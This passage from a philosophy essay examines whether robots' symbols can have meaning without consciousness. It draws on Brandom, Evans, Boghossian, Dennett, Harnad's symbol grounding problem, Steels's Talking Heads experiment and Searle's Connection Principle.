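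Brandom took this idea from Wilfrid Sellars, whose 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* attacked what the philosopher H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view" of the word "red". On that view, the word has its meaning because it has the grammar of a predicate and people respond to red things with it. Sellars agreed that the German word "rot" could not mean red unless German speakers associated it with red things. But he argued that saying "rot" means red is saying that it plays the same role in German as "red" plays in English, and that this role can involve much more than a response to a color. He concluded that, in a sense, one has no concept of an observable property "unless one has them all". That is surely too strong if it means that a child must master turquoise before red. Brandom makes the more modest claim that having any concept requires having many.

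Presumably the parrot is conscious and red things look some way to it. If so, it lacks something other than experience. Brandom calls the difference between the parrot and the person one of sentience versus sapience, roughly being able to feel versus being able to understand. He adds that it is uninformative to say the person is "aware" of the color and the parrot is not, because "aware" here just means that the person understands. The example shows that one can explain what the parrot lacks without mentioning consciousness, but it does not show that a machine without experience could understand.

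With more training, the parrot could learn to say "colored" after "red" and to squawk when someone calls a red thing green. A hundred such habits probably would not amount to understanding, and Brandom does not think that habits alone are enough. In his view, a remark has conceptual content because it belongs to a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which some moves are correct and others are not. Nobody asks the two-sensor robot for its reasons, so if correctness can come only from such a practice, the robot's inferences are correct or incorrect only by its engineers' standards. Someone who accepts a function-based theory could reply that learning also supplies a standard of correctness, even without a community.

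### Thoughts with parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a requirement on thought that he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a nurse who can think that the dog is asleep and the patient is hungry can also think that the dog is hungry and the patient is asleep. Evans's reason was that thinking that the dog is asleep draws on two abilities, one for thinking of the dog and one for thinking of things as asleep, and a person can use each without the other.

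A machine that can freely combine names for 20 places with predicates for 30 kinds of thing has 600 possible thoughts built from only 50 symbols. A machine like the corridor robot, whose symbols have no parts, would need 600 symbols for the same thoughts. The engineers read D as "a dog is in the corridor", but no part of D stands for dogs and no part for the corridor, so the robot can't use D to represent a dog in the ward. McCarthy conceded the same about his thermostat. He saw no need to say that it understands "too cold", because the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

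Philosophers disagree about how freely a thinker must be able to recombine concepts. Someone who can think that the dog is asleep and that seven is prime may not be able to make sense of the thought that seven is asleep. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) reports considerable debate about what the constraint should require, and *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for Evans's strong version but offers a new argument for a weaker one.

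In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn held that in people, and probably in many animals, the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say only one of these sentences, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that this is because both thoughts consist of the same inner symbols in a different arrangement. They were arguing against the theory that the mind is a network of associated units. Such a network could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second, so the theory does not explain why anyone who can think one can also think the other.

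Recombination is a plausible requirement for thought, but a system can meet it without thinking. A hospital's booking database can attach any of its 30 labels to any of its 20 rooms, but nobody supposes it thinks about rooms. The database also draws no inferences from the labels, which is a reason to combine Evans's requirement with Brandom's.

### Meaning from inference

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a symbol's meaning lies at least partly in its connections with other symbols in reasoning. It works best for logical words, since assuming that the corridor robot reasons well already rules out some interpretations of its arrow. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a promising account treats a symbol for "and" in the same way.

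Inferential connections alone are not enough to determine what a symbol such as D means, because the same connections might fit a war and a chess game equally well. In 1986, Block therefore defended a two-factor theory, in which a symbol's meaning depends on both its role inside the head and its relation to the world outside. In the two-sensor robot, rules such as "dogs are warm" would give DOG its internal role, and the camera would connect it to dogs.

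It is hard to say which rules count toward a symbol's meaning. If all of them do, the meaning of DOG changes when the hospital adds a rule that dogs may visit on Sundays, and two robots with slightly different rules can never mean the same thing. If only some do, there must be a reason to include "dogs are animals" and leave out the rule about Sundays, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Georges Rey, who suggested the war-and-chess example to Fodor, described in the 1980s what a minimal thinking machine might contain. It would have a formal language with rules of deduction, a method for choosing the best hypothesis given its evidence, a set of preferences with a procedure for choosing actions, sensors that supply evidence, and mechanisms that carry out the chosen acts. Rey thought that people could program such a machine on ordinary computers. The machines discussed so far compare as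 follows:

| Test | Thermostat | Corridor robot | Two-sensor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws consequences from its states | no | only from D to "the corridor is blocked" | yes, within a small set of symbols |
| Recombines its symbols | no | no | yes |
| Can represent both "the dog follows the nurse" and "the nurse follows the dog" | no | no | only with an added symbol for following |
| Has symbols whose roles in reasoning could fix part of their meaning | no | hardly | yes |
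| Has perception, inference, decision and a language | a sensor and a fixed response | a sensor, one rule and a fixed response | all but a real procedure for deciding |

The two-sensor robot works differently from a robot with a fixed circuit, even when the two behave the same way. An engineer could wire the corridor robot so that D came on only when the camera detected a dog shape and the heat sensor detected warmth. It would then ignore the photograph too, without any reasoning. But suppose the hospital's dogs start wearing cooling vests that hide their warmth. Engineers can delete the two-sensor robot's rule that dogs are warm, which changes every conclusion that depended on it, whereas they have to find and rewire the circuit in the corridor robot.

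Rey expected most people to deny that his machine would be conscious. If they also agree that it thinks, they must accept that thought doesn't require consciousness. Rey more radically concluded that there is reason to doubt whether consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, exists at all. Evans, by contrast, thought that sensory information becomes conscious experience when it feeds into a system that applies concepts and reasons, so he might have counted Rey's machine as conscious. On either view, one can explain what makes the machine a thinker without first assuming that it has experiences.

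### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses an example to show that one judgment can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. Whenever a certain depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", the thought causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering. Under Boghossian's proposed Taking Condition, a person infers something only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The article appeared in print in 2014 and started a long debate.

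The condition explains why a mathematician is upset to learn that a step in a proof is not deductively valid, while a scientist need not be upset to learn this about an inference. They took their premises to give different kinds of support. It also explains why an ordinary person could not infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even though, as Boghossian assumes, it follows from them. Without the proof, they could not see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

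It also counts against the idea that reasoning is symbol processing that preserves truth. The corridor robot derives "B" from "D" and "D → B" without taking the premises to support the conclusion. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, concluded in 2007 that simple robots cannot reason, because they have no beliefs about propositions and so can't ask whether one is consistent with another. Boghossian thinks this requires too much of a reasoner. A child playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree, reasons that the friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and looks behind the hedge instead. The child seems to be reasoning but may have no concept of a proposition.

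If Boghossian is right, conceptual role semantics also faces a problem. He argues that reasoning operates on the contents of thoughts and not on bare symbols. On this view, a person reasons with "if" in a certain way because of what it means, so the reasoning can't give it that meaning. He allows that content and inference might both arise from some more primitive processing of symbols, though he thinks this would be hard to explain in detail.

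The condition leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose the engineers try to supply what the robot lacks by storing a third string, which they read as "if D and D → B are both true, then B is true". The robot now has three premises, and it must take these three to support B. So the engineers store a fourth string, and the problem returns. It does not help to say that taking is a matter of following a rule. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, derives the regress from two claims:

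1. Every inference is a case of following a rule.
2. Following a rule always involves an inference.

Boghossian illustrates the second claim with a rule to answer every email immediately. To follow it, a person must notice that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires an answer. By the first claim, drawing this conclusion means following another rule, which by the second claim involves another inference, and so on without end. Wright adds that unconscious mechanisms would be no better than people at completing an infinite series of steps.

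In 2012, Boghossian kept the Taking Condition and gave up hope of analyzing what it is to follow a rule. He admitted that reasoning might then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture as consciousness is. Wright prefers to drop the condition. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, but she need not think of them as good reasons. A child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright suggests that inference works the same way: a person accepts a premise and comes to accept the conclusion for that reason. He concedes that he has no analysis of what it is to do something for a reason. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we can understand inference without it.

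Computers give some support to Wright. The robot can derive B from the two original strings because the circuit that matches them is not another string the robot has to consult. Any finite reasoner must at some point simply apply a rule. But this does not explain how the robot differs from the depressive, who also passes directly from one state to another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Inferential Transitions* that inference and association change in different ways. Breaking an association between two thoughts requires repeatedly presenting each without the other, but evidence can break an inference. For example, someone who learned that bananas are really red would stop concluding that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An inference also follows a logical rule that applies whatever the subject matter. They hold that if such a rule is built into the way a thinker's mind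 works, the thinker implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. A thinker can also do this explicitly, by being disposed to think "this, therefore that".

By this standard, the corridor robot makes no inference when it follows its instruction to wait if D is on and a delivery is due, because that instruction applies only to dogs and deliveries. The routine that derives "B" from "D" and "D → B" is a better candidate, because it works for any letters. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that inferences connect representations that already have meanings, so their account may explain how a machine could reason with D, but not what makes D mean dog.

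### Whether taking needs consciousness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that either kind of taking has to be conscious. In their example, a woman absorbed in Descartes doesn't consciously notice the apartment door opening. She knows that her landlord, the only person besides her roommate with a reason to come in, is abroad. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. The belief makes sense as a conclusion from what she knows, even though she wasn't aware of drawing it.

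Boghossian's original topic was conscious, voluntary reasoning, but his later defense also relies on states the thinker need not be conscious of. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018), he compares taking to the knowledge that guides someone unlocking a phone while thinking about other things. He now believes he can stop the regress. Basic takings come from intuition, a "vivid intellectual impression" that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A general attitude can then guide particular acts without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to use a backhand for any ball to the left. A vivid impression sounds like a conscious one, and if it must be conscious, a robot without experience could never acquire its first taking. But in 2012 he declined to say whether an intuition has any distinctive feel, and his answer to the regress does not seem to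 depend on its having one.

Boghossian excludes machines for another reason, which is that we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what they do, not the machines themselves. He also excludes animals, because he doubts that they could have chosen to reason differently. One of his examples is the piping plover, which feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for a creature it has found to be harmless. Plovers are presumably conscious, so his criterion is not consciousness. Boghossian also says that he is picking out the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge. A machine could be incapable of that kind of inference and still have symbols with meanings.

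In *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, Marcus argues that anyone who properly understands "It is raining and it is not raining" already sees that it can't be true, so they need no additional belief to reject it. He treats inference in a similar way. By "consciousness" he means that a person has beliefs in mind together so that they exclude their opposites. His belief that his name is Eric is conscious in this sense even when he has no experience of thinking it. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, describes something closer to a feeling. On this account, a person who reasons consciously senses that one fact means another, much as a listener senses what a speaker's words mean. Nes may be right about what conscious reasoning is like, but that is no reason to think that all reasoning must be conscious.

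### Dennett's alternative

Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be something whose behavior people can predict reliably and in detail from the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation. He called this method taking the intentional stance, and from 1971 onward he distinguished it from predicting what a thing will do from its physics or its design. A person playing chess against a computer can hardly calculate its voltages, but she can assume that it wants to win and will see the threat to its queen. Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a special ingredient that turns a state into a belief.

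In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett began with the thermostat. He noted that its control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. But engineers could add other ways of detecting cold, such as an eye that recognizes shivering people. The more connections the thermostat had, the fewer other situations its internal states would fit. Dennett thought there was no single moment when such a machine would begin to represent the world. By this standard, the two-sensor robot has somewhat more definite beliefs about dogs than the corridor robot, and a nurse has far more definite beliefs than either.

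In 1981, Block described a machine that makes prediction look like the wrong test for belief. The machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length in a table and answers each remark by looking up a suitable reply. A person could predict its answers very well by treating it as a believer, yet all the intelligence in them came from the people who wrote the table. Nobody will ever build this machine, because the table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. But if it would have no beliefs even if it existed, then beliefs depend on how a system produces its behavior as well as on how predictable it is, which favors the tests that concern inference and structure.

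Another common objection is that prediction requires a predictor who already has beliefs. Dennett answered that patterns in behavior are real whether or not anyone notices them. Martians who could predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something if they did not see that many different movements would all count as placing the same order.

Dennett also denied that people have original intentionality, so he could not say that D falls short by lacking it. On his view, if "it believes there is a dog" and "it believes there is something dog-shaped" predict the corridor robot's behavior equally well, there is no further fact about which belief it has, and he accepted that the same would be true of a person. This is the hardest part of his view to believe, because a nurse who thinks there is a dog in the corridor seems to know that her thought is about a dog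 and not a shape, even if both descriptions predict her behavior equally well.

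## Attempts to ground symbols in robots (1990 to 2016)

Dennett denied that any symbols, even those in people's heads, have meaning apart from interpretation. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, disagreed and thought engineers could build a robot whose symbols had meanings of their own. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

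Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one character, finds a string of others, looks those up, and never finds out what any of them means. The entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse", which helps only a reader who already knows the characters for stripes and horses. Harnad thought an adult might manage it with great difficulty, as cryptologists decipher ancient languages, because an adult has a first language and experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. A footnote to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* adds that all of Chinese literature would not help.

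Harnad compared a purely symbolic model of the mind to this second learner. The learner is presumably conscious but still can't work out what the characters mean, because the learner has no way to connect them to the things they stand for. The example therefore gives no reason to think that meaning requires experience.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle directed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic programs. It also notes that Harnad hoped to solve his problem. Harnad knew Fodor's answer, that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way, but he thought it left most of the problem unsolved, since readers would hardly need a dictionary's definitions if every word in it had such a connection.

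### From horses to zebras

Harnad's own proposal has four steps:

1. The system stores sensory copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. By comparing copies, it can tell two horses apart.
2. A detector picks out the features that distinguish horses from things the system might confuse with them, such as mules. Some detectors may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them. A neural network could do this if it received sensory copies together with feedback about their names.
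3. The system attaches a name, "horse", to whatever the detector picks out.
4. The system combines names into new symbols. If it has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the world in this way, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognize one at first sight.

The first three steps are not enough for meaning. According to Harnad, a sensory copy of a horse doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera image does, and a set of category names is only "an inert taxonomy". Producing "horse" whenever a horse appears is not the same as representing that this is a horse, because nothing in the system corresponds to "this" or "is". By that standard, the corridor robot's D does not mean that a dog is in the corridor. The two-sensor robot comes closer because it can recombine the parts of DOG(corridor), much as Evans's Generality Constraint requires.

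Harnad proposed that a system's symbols have intrinsic meaning if the system passes a formal test and a behavioral test. To pass the formal test, the system must combine symbols by explicit rules, and a consistent interpretation must fit the whole system. To pass the behavioral test, it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

The foxes are a problem for the second step, because feedback from a teacher determines whether a fox counts as a mistake. Harnad discusses a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people learn the word "gold" from samples that turn out to be fool's gold. He says that "gold" was still the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. That is plausible for people, but trying to pick out gold is already a state with content. Any uncertainty about what a symbol means also carries over to symbols defined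 in terms of it. If the robot defines "therapy dog" as DOG and VEST, and DOG really means dog-or-fox, then a fox in a vest fits the definition.

### Robots that made up their own words

The computer scientist Luc Steels, who worked with laboratories in Brussels and Paris, wanted robots to ground symbols without a human teacher. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), Steels recalls that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could already obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written the procedures for applying them. Steels was not satisfied with robots that learn from labeled examples either, because people choose the examples and supply the words.

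In the Talking Heads experiment, two steerable cameras faced a white board with colored geometric shapes on it. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe how software divided each camera's picture into objects and measured their color, brightness, size, form and position. Programs called agents took turns controlling the cameras. The agents started with no categories and no words.

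In each game, one agent was the speaker and the other the hearer. The speaker chose an object, say a red square beside a blue triangle and a green circle, and searched for a category that fitted only that object. If it had none, it made one by dividing one of its scales of measurement, for instance into left and right. It produced the word it had linked with the category, or a random string if it had no word yet. The hearer guessed which object the speaker had chosen and pointed to it by turning its camera. The game succeeded if the guess was right. After a wrong guess, the speaker pointed to the correct object, and the hearer stored a possible meaning for the word.

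Each agent kept a score for every link between a word and a category. A successful game raised the score of the link the agents used and lowered the scores of competing links, while a failed game lowered the score of the link they used. Suppose an agent has two words for red, "wabado" and "bolima", both scored at 0.5, and each success changes scores by 0.1. After one successful game with "wabado", its score is 0.6 and the score for "bolima" is 0.4. The agent will then prefer "wabado", which gives that word more chances to succeed. In this way, a population can settle on one word without anyone choosing it.

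The first run lasted four months in the summer of 1999, with agents moving over the internet between cameras in different cities. The population grew to just under 2,000 agents, which played 400,000 games and produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts. About 100 words formed a core vocabulary for concepts such as up, left, green and large. Members of the public could teach the agents words through a website, so the vocabulary was not entirely the agents' own. It also depended on accurate pointing. When a camera moved out of position, the false feedback destroyed the vocabulary the agents had built. In a later color-naming experiment with 20 agents, Steels reports "almost total success".

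One of the words, "bozopite", had two competing meanings for a time, large in area and large in width, because wide objects usually have a large area too. The ambiguity ended once the agents had met enough objects that fitted only one meaning, such as tall and narrow ones. Similarly, a robot that had to deal differently with dogs and foxes could come to have separate symbols for them. But if no game had separated area from width, nothing in the agents' history would have favored either meaning.

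The games also help a little with the problem of depth, which is whether a symbol is about an object or about the pattern on a sensor. The two cameras viewed the board from different angles, so they received different patterns. A game succeeded only if both agents picked out the same object, and distinctions based on subtle variations in the light seldom spread through the population. A word that works for both cameras is more likely to track something about the object than a symbol in a robot with a single camera. As with the corridor robot's microphone, though, the word could still stand for one pattern or the other rather than for the object.

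### Whether the problem was solved

In 2008 Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. He meant that researchers knew enough to set up experiments in which groups of agents create their own symbols and connect them to the world. He limited the claim to words that perception can ground, which excludes words such as "serendipity". Vogt made a narrower claim in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, that two robots had solved the problem in one setup.

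The Talking Heads would not have passed Harnad's formal test. An agent might use "malewina" for something high up, far to the left and not very red, but no part of the word stood for any one of these properties, so the agents could not recombine the parts to say something new. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thought that the step from tying symbols to things to relating symbols to each other needed the most research.

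In the same chapter, Steels also set a standard that his robots do not clearly meet. He wrote that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, as the color of a mushroom is to a person who wants to avoid poison. The agents distinguished red from blue because their program had them play a game in which this was useful, and nothing outside the game depended on whether they got the color right. Steels and colleagues say that they programmed in the agents' cooperation and the script for the game.

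Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, two philosophers of information, had proposed a much stricter standard, the zero semantical commitment condition, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). A solution may not assume that the robot has any meanings built in, and it may not let anyone who already understands the symbols supply their meanings. The robot may have sensors, memory and learning procedures, as long as these do not already involve meaning.

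They applied this condition to eight proposals and rejected all of them. To test Harnad's proposal, they imagined a robot with a video camera and asked where it would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If a neural network learned the category from selected examples, the trainer had supplied the category. If the network looked for patterns without labels, its designers still had to build in biases and check whether the results made sense. They also rejected a system that learned from rewards and punishments, because its programmer had chosen the goals. In their view, none of these robots could develop meanings from scratch.

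One objection to Vogt's robots was that agents need meaningful symbols before they can share them, so adding more robots helps no more than adding more learners who have only a Chinese dictionary. The comparison is unfair because the robots had sensors. The requirement that robots acquire meaning without outside help also seems too strict. Children probably inherit some of their categories and learn most of their words from adults, yet their thoughts are their own. It is not obvious why similar help must make a robot's thoughts borrowed.

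Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). They describe a robot with two parts. The first part moves around, and each kind of action, such as turning left, puts it in a particular internal state. The second part assigns an arbitrary symbol to that state, stores the pair and reuses the symbol whenever the state recurs. The state is the symbol's first meaning. The robot's goals play no role in this, and even a random or incorrect movement would give the symbol a meaning.

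Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, answered that a robot without goals cannot succeed or fail at anything, so it is no more an agent than a sunflower that turns toward the light, while a robot with goals breaks Taddeo and Floridi's condition. This is a serious objection, because a symbol can be false only if there is a difference between using it rightly and wrongly. The way the robots learn to use their symbols consistently is also a problem. Taddeo and Floridi rely on a simulated environment that gives extra energy to robots that form stable associations. But in 2005 they rejected another proposal because a programmer chose what its simulated evolution would favor, and a programmer would presumably have to set up this environment too.

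### An easy problem and a hard one

Müller was also unimpressed by Steels's robots. He asked for whom their games were a success, since people had defined success, and echoed Searle's remark about simulated lactation. He then divided the grounding problem in two, as Chalmers had divided the problem of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the behavior and function of meaning in machines. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning. Müller holds that the hard problem directly involves conscious experience, because the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. He thinks robotics has not addressed the hard problem and recommends working on the easy one.

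Some critics think robots have not solved the easy problem either. Müller cites Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who held that the robots lack the right causal organization because they have no desires and no precarious life of their own. This objection is separate from the claim that robots lack experience. Engineers might build a robot that would shut down permanently unless it learned to recognize its charging station. Its mistakes would then have consequences beyond losing a game, and it would not need to feel anything for this to be true, though it is debatable whether such a robot would have desires or a life of its own.

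Whether D can be true or false is not clearly part of either of Müller's problems. On a function-based theory, two robots could behave in the same way but have symbols with different truth conditions because their histories differ. Explaining this difference takes more than reproducing behavior, but it does not require a theory of experience. Müller brings in experience for reasons that concern understanding, and D might mean dog in a robot that understands nothing.

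### Harnad on feeling

Harnad added in 1990 that passing his two tests was "no guarantee" that a model had captured subjective meaning, though it was as close as anyone could hope to get. He later put more weight on this reservation. In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), he wrote that a robot nobody could tell from a person, even over a lifetime, might still be a zombie, with no experiences at all. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes a stronger statement he made in 2011. Harnad wrote that it feels like something to know, mean, believe, perceive, do or choose something, and that "without feeling, we would just be grounded Turing robots", which only act as if they did these things.

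So a robot that passed both tests would have had intrinsic meanings by Harnad's 1990 standard, but by his later standard it might mean nothing. His reason is that meaning something feels like something. Even if this is always true of people, it does not follow that meaning requires the feeling. Harnad's list includes doing things, and it does feel like something for a person to carry medicine down a corridor. The corridor robot feels nothing, yet it delivers the medicine, and it would be odd to insist that it only acts as if it had. One can reserve the word "do" for conscious beings, but that is a choice about how to use the word.

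If two robots had the same detectors, history and behavior, but only one had feelings, Harnad would say that only the robot with feelings means dog by its symbol. An opponent would say that both do. They would agree about which animals set off each symbol, how each robot learned to respond, what it does next and which robot has feelings. So far, they seem to disagree only about whether to call the other robot's state "meaning".

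The difference between the two robots would still matter a great deal morally. Harnad's 2008 essay is about the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who would never have kicked a dog, and asks whether Jaynes would have kicked a robot that was otherwise like the rest of us. It could be seriously wrong to kick the robot with feelings, whatever its symbols mean. But that is no reason to think its symbol for dogs can be true or false while the other robot's cannot. To show that, Harnad would need to identify something in the content of a thought that feeling supplies and causes, learning and behavior do not. Otherwise, his later position is mainly a decision to use "meaning" for something that only a conscious being can have.

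## Searle's argument that meaning depends on consciousness (1990 to 2003)

In 1990, well before Harnad's later essays, Searle argued that a thought always presents its object in a particular way, for example as water and not as H₂O, and that only consciousness can account for this.

In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, Searle concluded that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not list consciousness among the requirements. By 2010 he was describing the argument as proof that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift.

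Searle said in 1979 that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, but did not know how to demonstrate it. He later developed an argument, partly in response to cognitive science. Linguists had proposed that speakers follow grammatical rules they can never become aware of, and psychologists had proposed equally hidden inferences in perception. Many functionalists admitted that they could not explain experience but thought they could explain belief and desire without it. Searle suspected that researchers wanted to separate belief and desire from consciousness because nobody knew how to explain consciousness.

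### The Connection Principle

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks what makes an unconscious belief a mental state. People who believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, are usually not thinking about it. The fatty sheaths around their nerve fibers are also not conscious, and thinking depends on them, but they are not mental states. Searle answers that the belief, unlike the sheaths, is the sort of thing that could be conscious.

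He called this idea the Connection Principle. Under this principle, every unconscious intentional state is at least potentially conscious, so only a being that could have conscious intentional states has any intentional states at all. The state doesn't have to be conscious now, and repression or brain damage might even prevent someone from ever bringing a particular belief to mind.

Searle distinguished real intentionality from cases where people only talk as if something had it. People can describe water running downhill as trying to reach the bottom and calculating the slope, but if that were literally true, everything would have a mind. He thought real intentional states, unlike these cases, have what he called an aspectual shape.

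According to Searle, every intentional state has an aspectual shape, meaning that it presents its object under some aspects and not others. A person can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Similarly, Oedipus's desire presented his bride as Jocasta and not as his mother. Perception has aspects too, since a person sees a car from a certain side and as having a certain color. Searle holds that this shape is part of what makes a state the state it is, and that it must matter to the thinker.

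### The steps of the argument

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Unconscious intentional states, such as a sleeper's beliefs, are genuinely intentional.
2. Every genuinely intentional state has an aspectual shape.
3. So unconscious intentional states have aspectual shapes.
4. An unconscious state does not have its aspectual shape in itself.
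5. So it must get its aspectual shape from something else.
6. It can get it only from the fact that, if it were conscious, it would have that shape in itself.
7. So every unconscious intentional state could be conscious.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. To support it, Searle describes a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. While he sleeps, nothing in his brain bears on this belief except the state of his neurons, and Searle holds that there are no aspects at the level of neurons. Even if a perfect science of the brain could reveal that someone wanted water and not H₂O, the scientists would be inferring the desire from the neurons, using a law that connects the two.

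Searle concludes that the sleeper has the belief because his brain can produce a conscious thought with the right aspect. He compares this with a bottle of poison on a shelf, whose contents are poison because of what they could do, even though they aren't poisoning anybody.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The sleeper's neurons are also connected to things outside his head, and causal and function-based theories rely on these connections. Such theories can easily distinguish some aspects. Suppose an observatory robot has one symbol that comes on when Venus appears after sunset and another that comes on when it appears before sunrise. The two symbols have different forms and different causes, so the robot could record that the evening star is up without recording anything about the morning star. Searle's argument therefore needs a case in which two aspects have exactly the same causes.

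In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nothing in people's behavior determines whether they use a word to mean a rabbit, undetached rabbit parts (such as ears and legs that are still on the animal), or a stage in the life of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, the other two are also present, so someone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at its attached parts. Asking more questions won't help, because one can reinterpret the answers too.

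Searle used this example to answer an objection from Ned Block, who had asked why there could not be a zombie with beliefs and desires but no consciousness. Searle replied that nothing could make the zombie's word mean "rabbit" rather than "stage of a rabbit". Its words and thoughts would therefore have no aspectual shape, and so no intentionality. Since our words sometimes have definite meanings, he concluded that Quine's theory of meaning was a good one for zombies but not for us.

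Searle's reply concerns the zombie's behavior, and Kriegel extends the point to causes, information and functions. If someone unconsciously believes that there are rabbits in England, their neurons have the same connections with English rabbits as with undetached parts of those rabbits, so these connections cannot determine whether the belief is about rabbits or rabbit parts.

The corridor robot's symbol D has the same problem. Every camera frame with a dog in it also contains undetached dog parts, so whenever D is on, a dog and undetached dog parts are equally likely to be present. No software improvement could separate dogs from their undetached parts the way it could separate dogs from foxes. Fodor's asymmetric dependence doesn't help, because anything that stopped dogs from causing D would also stop their parts from causing it, and vice versa. Learning doesn't help either, because the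 robot avoids hitting a dog exactly when it avoids hitting the dog's parts.

The ability to count would not by itself settle what the robot means. With one dog in the corridor, a robot that could count would write "1", although the dog has many parts, but an interpreter can take "1" to mean that all the parts belong to a single animal. Under Rupert's theory, which allows only natural kinds as meanings, the robot would presumably mean "dog", since dogs are a species and attached legs are not. Searle could fairly ask what about the robot makes this restriction correct. His example is therefore a real difficulty for causal theories, and a harder one than the foxes.

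### What gives a conscious thought its aspect

The rabbit example helps Searle only if consciousness solves the problem. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, asks in what sense a sleeper's neurons are not enough to give his belief an aspect. If Searle means only that nobody could deduce the aspect from a description of the neurons, the neurons might still produce it, even during sleep. If he means that neurons cannot produce aspects at all, then they can't do so in conscious thought either, which contradicts his view that brain processes cause all mental states. If he means that they fail to do so only when a state is unconscious, he is assuming what he set out to prove.

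Searle replied that describing the neurons does not describe the aspect. Ludwig accepts this but points out that it does not show that an unconscious state has no aspect, since the same is true of the neurons of someone who is awake. Ludwig still believes that the Connection Principle is true, but he thinks a better argument for it would begin by asking what makes an unconscious belief belong to one person and not another.

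Kriegel raises a similar dilemma about links to the world. When someone consciously thinks about rabbits, something must make the thought be about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. If it is a subtle natural relation between the person's neurons and rabbits, Searle has given no reason why an unconscious state could not have the same relation. The alternative is something supernatural, which few philosophers would accept.

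Searle's best answer is probably that consciousness itself gives the thought its aspect. He regarded consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, so this would be a natural explanation, and one that could not apply to unconscious states. The first possibility in Kriegel's dilemma covers only relations between neurons and rabbits, so the dilemma does not clearly rule out this answer.

But Searle would still have to explain how consciousness gives a thought a definite aspect. A nurse who sees the therapy dog also sees its attached head, legs and tail, and it is hard to find anything in how the scene looks that favors "dog" over "undetached dog parts". Her certainty that she is thinking about a dog is good evidence that her thought has a definite aspect, but not that her experience supplies it. Other philosophers later developed theories of how experience could do this, but Searle's argument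 does not include one. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), complained that he had given no reason why the missing ingredient should be consciousness and not "relative humidity or time of day".

### What "potentially conscious" means

Fodor and Lepore mainly argued that Searle had never stated the principle clearly enough. If "potentially conscious" means only that one can imagine the state being conscious, the principle is too weak to conflict with anyone's view. They imagined a pill that would let people observe their own unconscious processing of grammar. Linguists who say this processing is unconscious can accept that such a pill is conceivable, and even that someone might invent it.

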